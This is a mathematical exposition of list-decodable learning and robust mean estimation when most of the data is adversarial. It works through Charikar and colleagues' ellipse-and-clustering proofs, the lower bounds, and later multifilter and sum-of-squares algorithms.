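This replaces the separate parameters with a single one. We still need to replace the observed losses with the population loss. The segment from w* to w_avg has length at most 2r, and the same bound limits how fast the weighted sum of f-bar − fᵢ can change along it. Switching to the population loss therefore adds at most 2·alpha·n·r·S to the comparison between w_avg and w*.

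Outside the tangent-plane step, the proof needs convex losses only so that a computer can solve the optimization problems. The tangent-plane step doesn't involve the adversary's functions, so they need to be convex only for the same reason.

### Keeping the ellipse small

Both parts of the error are now under control if tr(Ŷ) is. To find the functions that inflate it, the algorithm computes a substitute parameter uᵢ for each function. This is the average of the ŵⱼ that makes fᵢ smallest, where no single ŵⱼ may have a share above 2/(alpha·n) in the average. The cap means that at least alpha·n/2 functions must contribute to each substitute. Let

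zᵢ = fᵢ(uᵢ) − fᵢ(ŵᵢ)

be the extra loss from using the substitute. For any function that still has weight, zᵢ cannot be negative, because uᵢ lies in the ellipse and ŵᵢ is the best parameter for fᵢ there.

The substitutes fit in a small ellipse whatever the adversary does. Because uᵢ is an average, uᵢuᵢᵀ is at most the same average of the matrices ŵⱼŵⱼᵀ. The cap on shares makes this at most (2/(alpha·n))·Σⱼ ŵⱼŵⱼᵀ, whose trace is at most 2r²/alpha, since each of the n parameters has length at most r. The substitutes, together with this ellipse, are another alternative to the solution, and comparing objectives gives

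tr(Ŷ) ≤ 2r²/alpha + (1/lambda)·Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ,

where the sum runs over all n functions. The ellipse can be large only if switching to the substitutes would be expensive.

The good functions can account for only a limited part of that expense. As long as they keep at least half of their weight, w_avg is one of the permitted averages, so fᵢ(uᵢ) is at most fᵢ(w_avg). The bound on the statistical error then gives

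Σ_good cᵢzᵢ ≤ alpha·n·S·(√tr(Ŷ) + r).

The preprint omits the factor S from this inequality but includes it in later steps.

To remove outliers, the algorithm multiplies each weight cᵢ by 1 − zᵢ/z_max, where z_max is the largest zᵢ among functions that still have weight, so each function loses weight in proportion to cᵢzᵢ. Whenever the trace is above 6r²/alpha, the good functions' share of the lost weight is at most alpha/2.

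To see why, suppose their share were larger. The sum of cᵢzᵢ over all functions would then be less than 2/alpha times the sum over the good ones, and so less than 2·n·S·(√tr(Ŷ) + r). Substituting this and the value of lambda into the bound on the trace, and writing the trace as y·r²/alpha, gives

y ≤ 2 + (√y + √alpha)/√2.

At y = 6 the right-hand side is at most 4.5, and for larger y it grows more slowly than y, so no y ≥ 6 satisfies the inequality. This contradicts the assumption that the trace was above 6r²/alpha.

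### Why the good functions keep half their weight

The good functions are a fraction alpha of the total but suffer at most a fraction alpha/2 of the losses, so they lose weight at most half as fast, proportionally, as the whole set. For example, if 100 of 1,000 functions are good and the algorithm has removed 600 units of weight, at most 30 of those units came from good functions. Even removing all 1,000 units would cost them only 50. In symbols, the inequality

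Σ_good cᵢ ≥ alpha·n/2 + (alpha/2)·Σᵢ cᵢ

holds with equality at the start, and each round lowers the right-hand side at least as much as the left. The good functions therefore always keep at least alpha·n/2 of their weight. The argument is not circular, because each round relies only on the weight that remained after the round before. Every round also reduces at least one weight to zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop, and it stops only when the trace is at most 6r²/alpha.

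The proof does not show that the algorithm removes the bad functions. Those that do not stretch the ellipse can keep their full weight, but they do no damage because the good functions have their own parameters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) used a related step to estimate means, a filter that finds the direction in which the data vary most and, if the variance is too large, removes the points responsible. Charikar and colleagues say that this removal step seems tighter than their own, and their general bound does stay at order S·r even when every function is good.

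### Adding up the terms

When the algorithm stops, the bounds on the two kinds of error combine to give

Σ_good cᵢ·(f-bar(w_avg) − f-bar(w*)) ≤ lambda·r² + alpha·n·S·(√tr(Ŷ) + r) + 2·alpha·n·r·S.

In units of √alpha·n·r·S, the terms on the right are:

| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Optimization error, lambda·r² | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| Statistical error from the ellipse, with trace at most 6r²/alpha | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
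| Remaining statistical error | 3·√alpha, at most 3 |

The total is at most 8.28, which Charikar and colleagues round up to 9. Dividing by the remaining good weight, which is at least alpha·n/2, gives a bound of 18·S·r/√alpha. When alpha is at most one half, the same sum gives 14.8 instead of 18.

The choice of lambda makes the first two terms similar in size. A larger penalty would increase the optimization error, while a much smaller one would let the ellipse grow before the algorithm could safely conclude that the bad functions were responsible.

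### Errors on individual good functions

The theorem concerns an average over the good functions, so the errors on a few of them could still be very large. For a good function that still has weight, the error fᵢ(w_avg) − fᵢ(ŵᵢ) is never negative, because ŵᵢ is the best parameter for fᵢ in the ellipse. Charikar and colleagues ask whether an adversary can make these errors heavy-tailed even when the good data is well behaved.

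The answer depends on a refined version of S. For a fraction epsilon, let S_epsilon be the largest value of the spectral norm bound on any subset with at least epsilon·alpha·n of the good functions:

S_epsilon = max over w and T of ‖[Δᵢ(w)] for i in T‖ / √|T|,

where the norm is the largest singular value. Taking epsilon = 1 gives S itself. Now let bᵢ be any weights between 0 and 1 on the good functions, with total B at least epsilon·alpha·n. Charikar and colleagues prove what they call a local Hölder inequality:

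|Σ_good bᵢ⟨Δᵢ, vᵢ⟩| ≤ B·S_epsilon·√tr(Y).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the left-hand side by B·Σ bᵢ⟨Δᵢ, vᵢ⟩². The ellipse constraint bounds each ⟨Δᵢ, vᵢ⟩² by ΔᵢᵀYΔᵢ, so it remains to show that Σ bᵢΔᵢᵀYΔᵢ is at most B·tr(Y)·S_epsilon². Both sides are linear in the weights, so it is enough to check the case where every weight is 0 or 1. Such weights correspond to a subset, and the inequality follows from the definition of S_epsilon.

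The earlier bound had alpha·n·S in place of B·S_epsilon, so it was weak for small groups of functions. With the local version, the statistical-error argument works for any group containing at least a fraction epsilon of the good functions. That argument compares the functions with the group's own average parameter instead of w_avg. The theorem accounts for this difference because it bounds how much the population loss at w_avg can exceed the loss at any other parameter. With the constants above and alpha at most one half, the group's average error is at most 20·S_epsilon·r/√alpha. A group this large made up only of good functions with errors above that level would violate the bound, so less than a fraction epsilon of the good functions have errors that large.

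How fast the bound grows as epsilon shrinks depends on the good data. The largest singular value of a subset's gradients cannot exceed that of the full set, so S_epsilon is at most about S/√epsilon. If the gradients are sub-Gaussian with parameter sigma and do not change too abruptly with w, then S_epsilon is of order sigma·√log(2/epsilon), given enough data. The table compares the resulting bounds in units of S·r/√alpha (with sigma in place of S in the last column), leaving out constants:

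| Good functions that may exceed the bound | From the average error alone | From S | From sub-Gaussian gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.8 |

The fraction of good functions with errors above t·S·r/√alpha falls at least as fast as 1/t², up to a constant. With sub-Gaussian gradients, the fraction above t·sigma·r/√alpha falls like exp(−c·t²) for some constant c > 0. These limits on the tails hold whatever an adversary does, although it can affect the scale of the errors.

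The last column requires n to be roughly d/(epsilon·alpha), because S_epsilon has to hold for groups of only epsilon·alpha·n functions. With 10,000 dimensions, alpha = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.01, that is about ten million functions.

The same concentration lets the algorithm remove outliers more gently. It can lower a function's weight only when zᵢ exceeds a threshold that good functions rarely reach, rather than whenever zᵢ is positive. The reduction then depends only on the excess over the threshold. With this change, the good functions lose at most a fraction epsilon/2 of their weight instead of one half, but the trace limit has to be several times larger, and lambda has to scale with S_epsilon instead of S.

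With nearly flat losses, two parameters can give almost the same loss and still be far apart. Strong convexity rules this out, so nearly all the good functions' parameters are close to w*, and the learner can look for them by clustering.

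## Estimating a mean: from an ellipse to a short list

Squared distance is the simplest strongly convex loss. Take fᵢ(w) = ½‖w − xᵢ‖², where the factor of one half makes the curvature constant kappa equal to 1. The excess loss of w is then half its squared distance from mu, and the theorem for general losses becomes

‖w_avg − mu‖² ≤ 36·S·r/√alpha.

This bound still grows with r. If alpha is 0.1 and r is a million times S, the bound on the distance from w_avg to mu is about 10,700·S. That is far less than r, but a typical good point in the example with 10,000 dimensions is only about 100·S from mu. Running the algorithm again in a ball of radius 10,700·S around w_avg would reduce the bound to about 1,100·S, and a third run would reduce it to about 350·S. The learner can't compute w_avg, but strong convexity lets it narrow the search to a few candidate centers.

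### Most good parameters land near w*

When the loss is squared distance, ŵᵢ is the permitted point of the ellipse closest to xᵢ. Because the ellipse has only a few long axes, moving each good point to the nearest point in it removes most of the scatter.

The proof sharpens the tangent-plane step from the general theorem. A strongly convex function lies above its tangent planes by at least kappa/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. If w_b is the average parameter of some group of good functions, then

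fᵢ(w_b) − fᵢ(ŵᵢ) ≤ ⟨∇fᵢ(w_b), w_b − ŵᵢ⟩ − (kappa/2)·‖ŵᵢ − w_b‖².

As before, the left-hand side is never negative. The local Hölder inequality bounds the sum of the inner products over any group that contains at least a fraction epsilon of the good functions. The average squared distance from w_b within such a group is therefore at most (2/kappa)·S_epsilon·(√tr(Ŷ) + r). Measuring the distances from w_avg instead multiplies this bound by eight. The population loss is also strongly convex, and its excess at w_avg is small, so w_avg is close to w*.

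Putting these steps together, Charikar and colleagues show that for any omega ≥ 1,

‖ŵᵢ − w*‖² ≤ C·omega·r·S_epsilon/(kappa·√alpha)

for all but a fraction epsilon/omega² of the good functions, where C is a fixed constant. A larger omega weakens the distance bound but allows fewer exceptions. Doubling omega, for example, doubles the squared distance and divides the number of exceptions by four.

### Dividing the parameters without splitting the good ones

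Nearly all the good parameters now lie in a ball much smaller than the original one. The learner could divide all n parameters into clusters and search near each one, but the adversary influences where the bad parameters lie. If the learner put every pair of nearby parameters in the same cluster, a trail of bad parameters could connect the good ones to places far away. A fixed grid would keep the clusters small, but a grid boundary might split the good parameters.

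Charikar and colleagues use a padded decomposition, a tool that Fakcharoenphol and colleagues developed in 2003 for general metric spaces. It is a random partition into pieces no wider than a set limit. Each point has at least a stated probability of falling in the same piece as all its neighbours within a distance tau.

The construction uses balls of a random size. Suppose that no two good parameters are more than tau apart.

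1. Choose k at random from the whole numbers between 2 and k_max.
2. Pick one of the n parameters at random, and make a piece out of every remaining parameter within k·tau of it.
3. Repeat the second step with the same k until no parameters remain.

Only the first ball to touch the good cluster matters, because it either contains the whole cluster or splits it. Let N(k) be the number of parameters within k·tau of at least one good parameter. The centre of that first ball is equally likely to be any of these N(k) parameters. If the centre is also within (k − 1)·tau of a good parameter, the ball contains all the other good parameters, since they are at most tau further away. For a given k, the probability that the cluster is not split is therefore at least N(k − 1)/N(k).

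An adversary can make this ratio small for one value of k by crowding bad parameters into the corresponding shell around the good cluster. It cannot do this for many values of k, because the product of the ratios is N(1)/N(k_max), which is at least alpha, the good parameters' share of the total. The average ratio is at least the geometric mean, and so at least alpha^(1/(k_max − 1)), which is more than 7/8 when k_max is at least 1 + 8·log(1/alpha).

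For alpha = 0.1, k_max is 20. If the adversary puts all its parameters in one shell, only one of the 19 possible values of k is dangerous, and the cluster survives with probability at least 95 per cent. The adversary does more damage by spreading them so that N(k) grows by 13 per cent from each shell to the next, but the cluster still survives with probability at least 89 per cent.

The drawback is that the pieces are wider than the good cluster by a factor of order log(1/alpha). The general construction has a factor of log(n), but a smaller one is possible here because the partition only has to keep intact a cluster that contains a fraction alpha of the points.

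### Repeated partitions and a vote

The full algorithm first runs the basic one on the whole ball, then proceeds in rounds. Let R be the current bound on the distance from w* to nearly all the good parameters, starting at r. Round t works as follows:

1. Draw a random partition with tau = 2R, since two parameters within R of w* are within 2R of each other.
2. For each piece, run the basic algorithm again, allowing only parameters in a ball that contains the piece with a margin of R. Each function receives a new parameter from the run for its own piece.
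3. Repeat both steps 112·log(t(t + 1)/delta) times, where delta is the permitted probability of failure, so that each function collects many new parameters.
4. For each function, keep a new parameter that lies within R/3 of at least half of those it collected. If there is none, leave the function out of later rounds.
5. Halve R.

With delta = 0.01, the first round uses 593 partitions and the twentieth uses 1,192. The number rises so that round t fails with probability at most delta/(t(t + 1)), and these probabilities add up to at most delta over any number of rounds.

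Each partition keeps the good cluster whole with probability at least 7/8, so with high probability at least 3/4 of the partitions do. In those runs, the margin ensures that the ball around the good piece contains w*, and most good functions receive a parameter within R/6 of w*. A few good functions may still receive inaccurate parameters in more than 1/8 of the runs despite an intact cluster. Every other good function receives accurate parameters in at least 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8 of all runs.

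Any two of these accurate parameters are within R/3 of each other, so the fourth step finds a parameter to keep. That parameter is within R/3 of at least half the collected parameters. Since a half and five eighths add up to more than one, at least one of these nearby parameters is accurate. The kept parameter is therefore within R/3 + R/6 = R/2 of w*, which justifies halving R.

A single run can reduce a large radius by much more than half. The proof settles for halving and uses the slack to raise omega, which reduces the number of good functions lost. This number quadruples from one round to the next as R shrinks, so the last round accounts for most of the losses. If the last round loses at most half of the permitted fraction epsilon, all the rounds together lose at most

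½·(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3

of it. The remaining third covers the final step.

### Choosing the list

The rounds stop when R falls below a constant times S_epsilon·log(2/alpha)/(kappa·√alpha). At that point, all but a fraction epsilon of the good parameters lie within a distance q of w*, where q is a constant times S_epsilon·√log(2/alpha)/(kappa·√alpha). The algorithm then picks centres one at a time. Each centre must have at least (1 − epsilon)·alpha·n parameters within 2q of it and must be more than 4q from every other centre. The algorithm stops when no other centre qualifies.

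The balls do not overlap, so the list has at most

⌊1/((1 − epsilon)·alpha)⌋

entries. With alpha = 0.1, this is 20 for epsilon = 0.5 and 11 for epsilon = 0.1. An adversary can add false entries, but each one requires a ball filled with almost as many parameters as the good set has.

A ball around any of the accurate good parameters contains all the others, so it satisfies the first rule. If the algorithm did not pick that parameter as a centre, some centre already lay within 4q of it. At least one centre is therefore within 5q of w*. This proves the main result for strongly convex losses, in which one entry on the list is within

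O(S_epsilon·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha)/kappa)

of w*, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The same bound holds for the distance from w* to the individual parameters of all but a fraction epsilon of the good functions. A simpler version of the theorem has S/√epsilon in place of S_epsilon.

The bound no longer depends on the radius r, which affects only the running time, since doubling r adds one round. The learner needs values for alpha and S_epsilon to run the algorithm, but it can safely underestimate alpha, which only makes the list longer and the bound weaker.

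The printed proof seems to omit a logarithmic factor. In the last round, the basic algorithm searches balls wider than R by a factor of order log(2/alpha), but the final distance calculation uses only R. Including the extra width changes the factor in the bound from sqrt(log(2/alpha)) to log(2/alpha), or from 1.7 to 3.0 at alpha = 0.1.

The unspecified constants matter far more. At alpha = 0.1 and kappa = 1, the inequalities in the proof imply that most good parameters are within a squared distance of about 470·r·S_epsilon of w*. This improves on r only while r exceeds 470·S_epsilon. Because the partitions have wide pieces, the radius is guaranteed to halve only while it exceeds several hundred thousand times S_epsilon. In 10,000 dimensions, a random good point is already much closer to w* than that. The algorithm may do far better than its proof guarantees, but the theorem mainly shows how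 the error scales, and in particular that it does not grow with the dimension.

### When only the covariance is bounded

For normally distributed data, S approaches sigma as the number of good points grows. If we know only that the target distribution has bounded covariance, a few extreme samples can make S larger. Suppose each sample equals plus or minus 100·sigma along one random axis out of 10,000 and zero along the others. The variance along every axis is sigma², but among 10,000 samples, the axis with the most nonzero values usually has six or seven, which makes its sample variance six or seven times sigma². Charikar and colleagues note that a classical bound by Rudelson (1999) allows the largest sample variance to be about log(n) times sigma², and holds only on average.

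Removing some samples solves the problem. In the example, keeping one sample per axis retains about 63 per cent of them and lowers the largest variance to 1.6·sigma². Charikar and colleagues prove that this is always possible. Given m ≥ d samples from any distribution with covariance bounded by sigma², with probability at least 1 − exp(−m/64) some subset containing at least half of them satisfies

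(average of ⟨x − mu, v⟩² over the subset) ≤ 24·sigma² for every unit vector v.

The spectral norm bound of this subset is therefore at most 4.9·sigma.

The analysis can treat this half as the good set and count the discarded samples as bad, because the general theorem depends on the good functions only through S. The spread is measured around the true mean mu, so the target is still mu even if the subset's mean is slightly different. The subset only has to exist, so the learner doesn't have to find it. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt and colleagues use the same technique and suggest that their result for random samples may be impossible without it.

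The proof builds the subset by considering the samples one at a time, using a technique that Batson and colleagues (2012) developed for approximating a dense graph with a sparse one. Let y = x − mu, and let M be half the sum of the matrices yyᵀ over the samples kept so far. The proof maintains a barrier

c = 4·sigma²·(d + number of samples kept)

above all the eigenvalues of M. It also keeps the sum of 1/(c − eigenvalue), taken over all d eigenvalues, at or below 1/(4·sigma²). This sum starts at exactly that value, because M is zero and c is 4·sigma²·d. An eigenvalue close to the barrier would make its own term very large, so the limit on the sum keeps all of them at a distance.

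Keeping a sample raises the barrier by 4·sigma², which lowers the sum so that the new matrix can be added. A standard formula for the inverse of a slightly changed matrix shows that the sample fits if a quadratic expression in y is at most 2. Because the covariance is bounded, this expression is at most 1/2 on average. By Markov's inequality, each sample fits with probability at least 3/4, regardless of the earlier samples, so it is very unlikely that fewer than half fit.

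At the end, every eigenvalue of M is below the barrier. Doubling M and dividing by the number of samples kept, which is at least d/2, gives the bound of 24·sigma². The bound has no logarithmic factor because each sample raises the barrier by the same amount.

With this result, the theorem for strongly convex losses covers any distribution with bounded covariance. Given n ≥ d/alpha points, so that at least d are good, the algorithm returns a list of O(1/alpha) candidates, one of which is within

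O(sigma·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha))

of the true mean, with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(alpha·n)), where Ω(·) hides a constant factor. In 10,000 dimensions with alpha = 0.1, the theorem asks for 100,000 points.

Discarding half of the good points is wasteful if the learner wants the shortest possible list. The proof can discard only a fraction epsilon/2, but then the bound on the variance grows like 1/epsilon. Because S_epsilon also grows as epsilon shrinks, the final error grows like 1/epsilon. The table shows the cost of a shorter list at alpha = 0.1, with each error bound relative to its own value at epsilon = 0.5:

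| epsilon | Longest possible list | Bounded covariance | Known S | Sub-Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Reducing the list from 20 candidates to 11 is easy for sub-Gaussian data, although the number of points must grow like 1/epsilon. If the data is only known to have bounded covariance, going from 11 to 10 is rarely worthwhile, because with a handful of verified samples one can usually choose among 11 candidates as easily as among 10.

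### When most of the data is good

The list has one entry when (1 − epsilon)·alpha exceeds 1/2, so the same algorithm also solves the ordinary problem with a corrupted minority. Charikar and colleagues state this for alpha of at least 0.51. Epsilon must be below 0.02 when alpha is 0.51 and below 1/3 when alpha is 0.75. Because the error grows like 1/epsilon, the bound at 0.51 is about 24 times the bound at 0.75. The bound necessarily grows without limit as alpha approaches 1/2.

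At alpha = 3/4, Charikar and colleagues compare their result with the two papers from 2016 that had removed most of the dependence on dimension:

| Method | Error | Points needed | Assumption on the good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | sigma·√log(d) | about d | bounded fourth moments |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | sigma | about d³ | normal distribution |
| Ellipse and clustering | sigma | about d | bounded covariance |

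The new method matches the better error and the smaller sample size under the weakest assumption. However, the older methods work even when the adversary can overwrite good points, and extending the new bound to that case weakens it by a factor of up to 1.15. Diakonikolas and colleagues also estimate the covariance, which makes their guarantee stronger when the data varies much more in some directions than in others.

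The older methods are better when corruption is rare. *Resilience* reports that if a fraction eta of the data is bad, the error is of order sigma·√(eta·log(d)) for Lai and colleagues' method and sigma·eta·√log(1/eta) for Diakonikolas and colleagues' method. The bounds below are for d = 10,000 dimensions, with sigma and the hidden constants set to one. Only the trend within each column is meaningful, because the constants differ between methods.

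| Bad fraction | Lai and colleagues | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Ellipse and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.83 |

The last column levels off because, as in the general theorem, the bound has no term for the number of bad functions. With a million clean points in 10,000 dimensions, the ordinary average has an error of about 0.1·sigma, so a learner who trusted the data would do better to use it. Charikar and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm could both handle a small alpha and have an error that vanishes as alpha approaches 1.

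## How accurate a list of means can be

When the good data has bounded covariance, the error bound for the ellipse and clustering method grows like sigma·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha) as the good fraction alpha shrinks. With the hidden constant set to one, the bound is 23·sigma at alpha = 0.01 and 315·sigma at alpha = 0.0001. Some of this growth could come from the algorithm or its proof rather than the problem itself. To find out how much is unavoidable, Charikar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of any method, however slow.

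### One normal cloud can hide many targets

Suppose the whole data set looks like a sample from a single normal distribution centred at zero. A fraction alpha of the points could still have come from a different normal distribution with mean mu, as long as the density of the whole data set is everywhere at least alpha times the density of this hidden group. The adversary can then choose the remaining points to make up the difference.

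A shifted copy of the cloud fails this test, because far out in the direction of mu its density exceeds the cloud's by an unlimited factor. A group that is narrower than the cloud in that direction can pass. If the cloud has standard deviation sigma in every direction, Charikar and colleagues show that a suitably narrowed group can have its mean at any distance up to t·sigma from the centre, where

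t = log(1/alpha)/√(1 + log(1/alpha)).

At alpha = 0.01, t is 1.95. A group centred at that distance has a standard deviation of 0.42·sigma in the direction of mu and the same spread as the cloud in every other direction.

The hidden mean can lie in any direction, and high-dimensional space has room for a great many well-separated means. Let sigma_k be the cloud's standard deviation in its k-th widest direction. Every point in a k-dimensional ball of radius t·sigma_k is then a possible mean. The ball has room for at least 2^k points that are more than half its radius apart, and one candidate can be within a quarter of the radius of only one of them. If the true mean is a random one of these points, a list of 2^(k−1) candidates misses it at least half the time, and the error is then at least

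(sigma_k/4)·log(1/alpha)/√(1 + log(1/alpha)).

At alpha = 0.01, this error is 0.49·sigma_k. In 10,000 dimensions with equal variance in each, a list of 2^9,999 candidates would still miss the true mean by 0.49·sigma half the time. More data would not help, because the data has the same distribution wherever the true mean lies.

The lemma also justifies using the spectral norm bound S, which measures the good data's spread in its widest direction instead of its average spread. Suppose the good data has standard deviation 10·sigma in 20 directions and sigma in the other 9,980. Its root-mean-square spread per direction is only 1.1·sigma, but at alpha = 0.01 a list of 524,288 candidates can still miss the mean by 4.9·sigma. Charikar and colleagues note that nearly the same proof works for the linear loss −⟨w, x⟩ with parameters of length at most r. The excess loss is then at least r times the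 expression above unless the list is exponentially long in k, so the dependence on both S and r in their general theorem is necessary for some losses. Combined with the conversion between the two models, the lemma also implies that the number of verified samples must grow with k.

The lower bound is much less informative about alpha. As alpha shrinks, it grows like √log(1/alpha), while the upper bound on the algorithm's error grows like √(1/alpha), apart from a logarithmic factor. Reducing alpha from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the lower bound from 0.49·sigma to 0.72·sigma, but makes the upper bound almost 14 times as large. The 2017 paper left the true dependence on alpha open.

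### Heavier tails, larger errors

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) essentially settled the question in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*. Both rates are correct, but under different assumptions. If the good data is only known to have bounded covariance, an error of order sigma/√alpha is unavoidable. If it is normally distributed with identity covariance, the best possible error is of order √log(1/alpha).

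A hypothetical survey shows why bounded covariance is such a weak assumption. Suppose people answer 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and one person in 100 says yes to each. If each yes is recorded as 10·sigma and each no as zero, the variance is just under sigma² in every direction. The people who said yes to any particular question make up one per cent of the data, and their answers also have variance below sigma² in every direction, so any of these 10,000 groups could be the good set. The means of any two groups are 14·sigma apart, so a candidate can be within 7·sigma of only one of them. A list of 5,000 candidates therefore has none within 7·sigma of the mean for at least half of the groups. For general alpha, the same construction gives an error of about 0.7·sigma/√alpha.

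The groups can be this far apart because bounded covariance allows one per cent of a distribution to lie ten standard deviations from its mean. A limit on higher moments rules this out. For an even number q, suppose the average of ⟨x − mu, v⟩^q is at most B^q for every unit vector v. The case q = 2 is bounded covariance. A fraction alpha of the distribution can then lie only about B/alpha^(1/q) from mu in any one direction, and the unavoidable error shrinks to that order, up to a constant that depends on q.

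The exponential-time search for stable sets gives matching upper bounds. Its best candidate has an error of at most 2·rho, where rho bounds the distance between the mean of all the good points and the mean of any fraction alpha/2 of them. By Hölder's inequality, rho is at most B·(2/alpha)^(1/q). The table gives the resulting bounds at alpha = 0.01, where the search returns fewer than 200 candidates. It assumes plenty of data and uses the moment bounds of a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma.

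| Assumption on the good data | Growth of the best error | Bound at alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | (1/alpha)^(1/2) | 28·sigma |
| Bounded fourth moments | (1/alpha)^(1/4) | 9.9·sigma |
| Bounded eighth moments | (1/alpha)^(1/8) | 6.9·sigma |
| Normal distribution | √log(1/alpha) | 5.8·sigma |

The ellipse method is therefore optimal for the assumption it makes, up to a factor of about √log(2/alpha). But it does not benefit from better-behaved data. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that its error bound stays at about 1/√alpha even when the good data is normally distributed with identity covariance.

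### What polynomial time can achieve

According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, this is because the ellipse method uses only the averages and covariances of the data (its first two moments), and an adversary can make these look completely ordinary.

Suppose one per cent of the data is good, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and a mean 9 units from the origin in some hidden direction. Along that direction, the adversary places the other 99 per cent around −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.42. In directions orthogonal to it, all the data follows the standard normal distribution. The data set then has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, so the first two moments can't be used to locate the good data. The fourth moment along the hidden direction is about 71, compared with 3 for a standard normal distribution.

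Diakonikolas and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses higher moments by examining polynomials of the data up to degree ℓ. When the good data is normal with identity covariance, the algorithm returns O(1/alpha) candidates, and its error is (1/alpha)^(1/(2ℓ)), up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on ℓ. This matches the best rate for bounded moments of order 2ℓ. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ℓ, but it grows roughly like (d/alpha)^O(ℓ) because the algorithm works with matrices that have about d^ℓ rows and columns. In 10,000 dimensions, a matrix for degree 2 has about 10^16 entries.

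Letting ℓ grow like log(1/alpha) reduces the error to about log(1/alpha)^(3/2). At alpha = 0.01 this is 9.9, compared with 2.1 for the optimal order, √log(1/alpha). The running time becomes (d/alpha)^O(log(1/alpha)), which is no longer polynomial in 1/alpha. A 2022 algorithm that Chen and colleagues use as a subroutine reaches the optimal order with O(1/alpha) candidates, in time d^O(log(1/alpha)) up to smaller factors.

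For distributions other than the normal, Raghavendra and Yau use sum-of-squares programming, a hierarchy of increasingly large semidefinite programs. Their algorithm requires the bound on the q-th moments to have a simple algebraic proof, which uses a sum of squared polynomials to show that the bound holds in every direction. The list's length is polynomial in 1/alpha, and the error is O(B/alpha^(2/q)). The exponent 2/q is twice the best possible, so the error bound grows more slowly than 1/√alpha only when q is at least 6. Raghavendra and Yau credit Kothari and Steinhardt with an earlier algorithm that has similar guarantees. Their own algorithm's running time is d raised to a power that is polynomial in 1/alpha.

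Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it unlikely that a fully polynomial algorithm can reach an error of order √log(1/alpha), because of a statistical-query lower bound. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function and receives its average over the data distribution, with a small error, but has no access to individual data points. Many standard methods can work this way, including gradient descent and methods based on moments. An adversary can defeat them by hiding the good data along one direction, as in the example above, while matching more of the moments of a normal distribution. Only averages of high-degree polynomials then give useful information, and the number of these polynomials grows exponentially with the degree.

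Such a bound rules out a large family of algorithms, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard for every algorithm. The standard counterexample is finding a hidden subset of bits from examples labeled by whether the sum of those bits is odd or even. Statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to do this, yet Gaussian elimination does it quickly from clean examples because it uses the exact values of individual examples. These papers give no comparable shortcut for list-decodable mean estimation, but they don't prove that none can exist.

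### Splitting the data with a multifilter

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues also replaces the semidefinite program with a faster computation. It extends the 2016 filter, which removes the points responsible for an unusually large variance and relies on most points being good. When most of the data is bad, a large variance may mean the data contains two plausible groups, with no way to determine which one to remove. A multifilter keeps both groups by splitting the data into two overlapping branches and continuing with each.

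The following simplified version uses polynomials of degree 1, which are just projections onto a line. It assumes that the good data is normally distributed and plentiful, so that nearly all good points lie within some margin R of their mean in every direction. A branch starts with all n points and goes through these steps:

1. Find the direction in which the branch's points vary most. If the variance is below a fixed limit, add the branch's mean to the list and stop.
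2. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction and look for a good place c to split them. One new branch gets every point below c + R, and the other gets every point above c − R, so points near c go to both.
3. If there is no good place to split, discard the points that lie far from the median.
4. Repeat, dropping any branch with fewer than alpha·n/2 points.

Because the branches overlap, one of them keeps nearly all the good points. The mean of the good points lies on one side of c, and the branch for that side extends at least R beyond the mean. A complete proof must also limit how many good points are lost in total over many splits. One way is to let a branch lose good points at most in proportion to all the points it discards, as the ellipse algorithm does with its weights.

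Because the branches overlap, careless splitting could produce an enormous number of them. To prevent this, the algorithm splits a branch only if the squared sizes of the two new branches add up to at most the squared size of the old one. For example, a branch can split into two with 70 and 40 per cent of its points, since 0.49 + 0.16 is less than 1, but not into two with 99 and 20 per cent. The squared sizes of all the branches therefore never add up to more than n². Each branch that reaches the list has at least alpha·n/2 points, so there are at most 4/alpha² of them. Merging candidates that are close together can shorten the list further.

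The same rule ensures that the third step removes the right points. Let a be the share of points above c − R and b the share above c + R. The new branches contain shares 1 − b and a of the points. If the split is not allowed, then (1 − b)² + a² > 1, so a² > 2b − b² ≥ b.

If no split is allowed anywhere, this squaring repeats every 2R. At most half the points lie above the median, fewer than 1/4 lie more than 2R above it, and the limits at 4R, 6R and 8R are 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. The same holds below the median. With alpha = 0.01, four steps show that the good mean is within 8R of the median, because otherwise half of the good points, which make up at least 1/400 of the branch, would lie further out. Points more than 9R from the median are then almost all bad, and the algorithm can discard them. The number of steps grows only like log(log(1/alpha)), so the variance limit hardly depends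 on alpha.

When a branch stops, it has variance at most V in every direction, and at least a fraction alpha/2 of its points are good. The mean of those good points is at most √(2V/alpha) from the mean of the branch, because a larger gap alone would push the variance above V. The error is therefore of order sigma/√alpha, apart from slowly growing factors, like that of the ellipse method. The higher-degree algorithm reduces the error further by searching for polynomials that vary more on the branch than they would on normal data.

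With 100,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, finding the direction of greatest variance takes a modest number of passes over a table of a billion numbers. The ellipse method solves an optimization problem with a billion unknowns for the parameters alone, plus a separate matrix constraint for each point. It may have to do this many times. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may be practical for small degrees.

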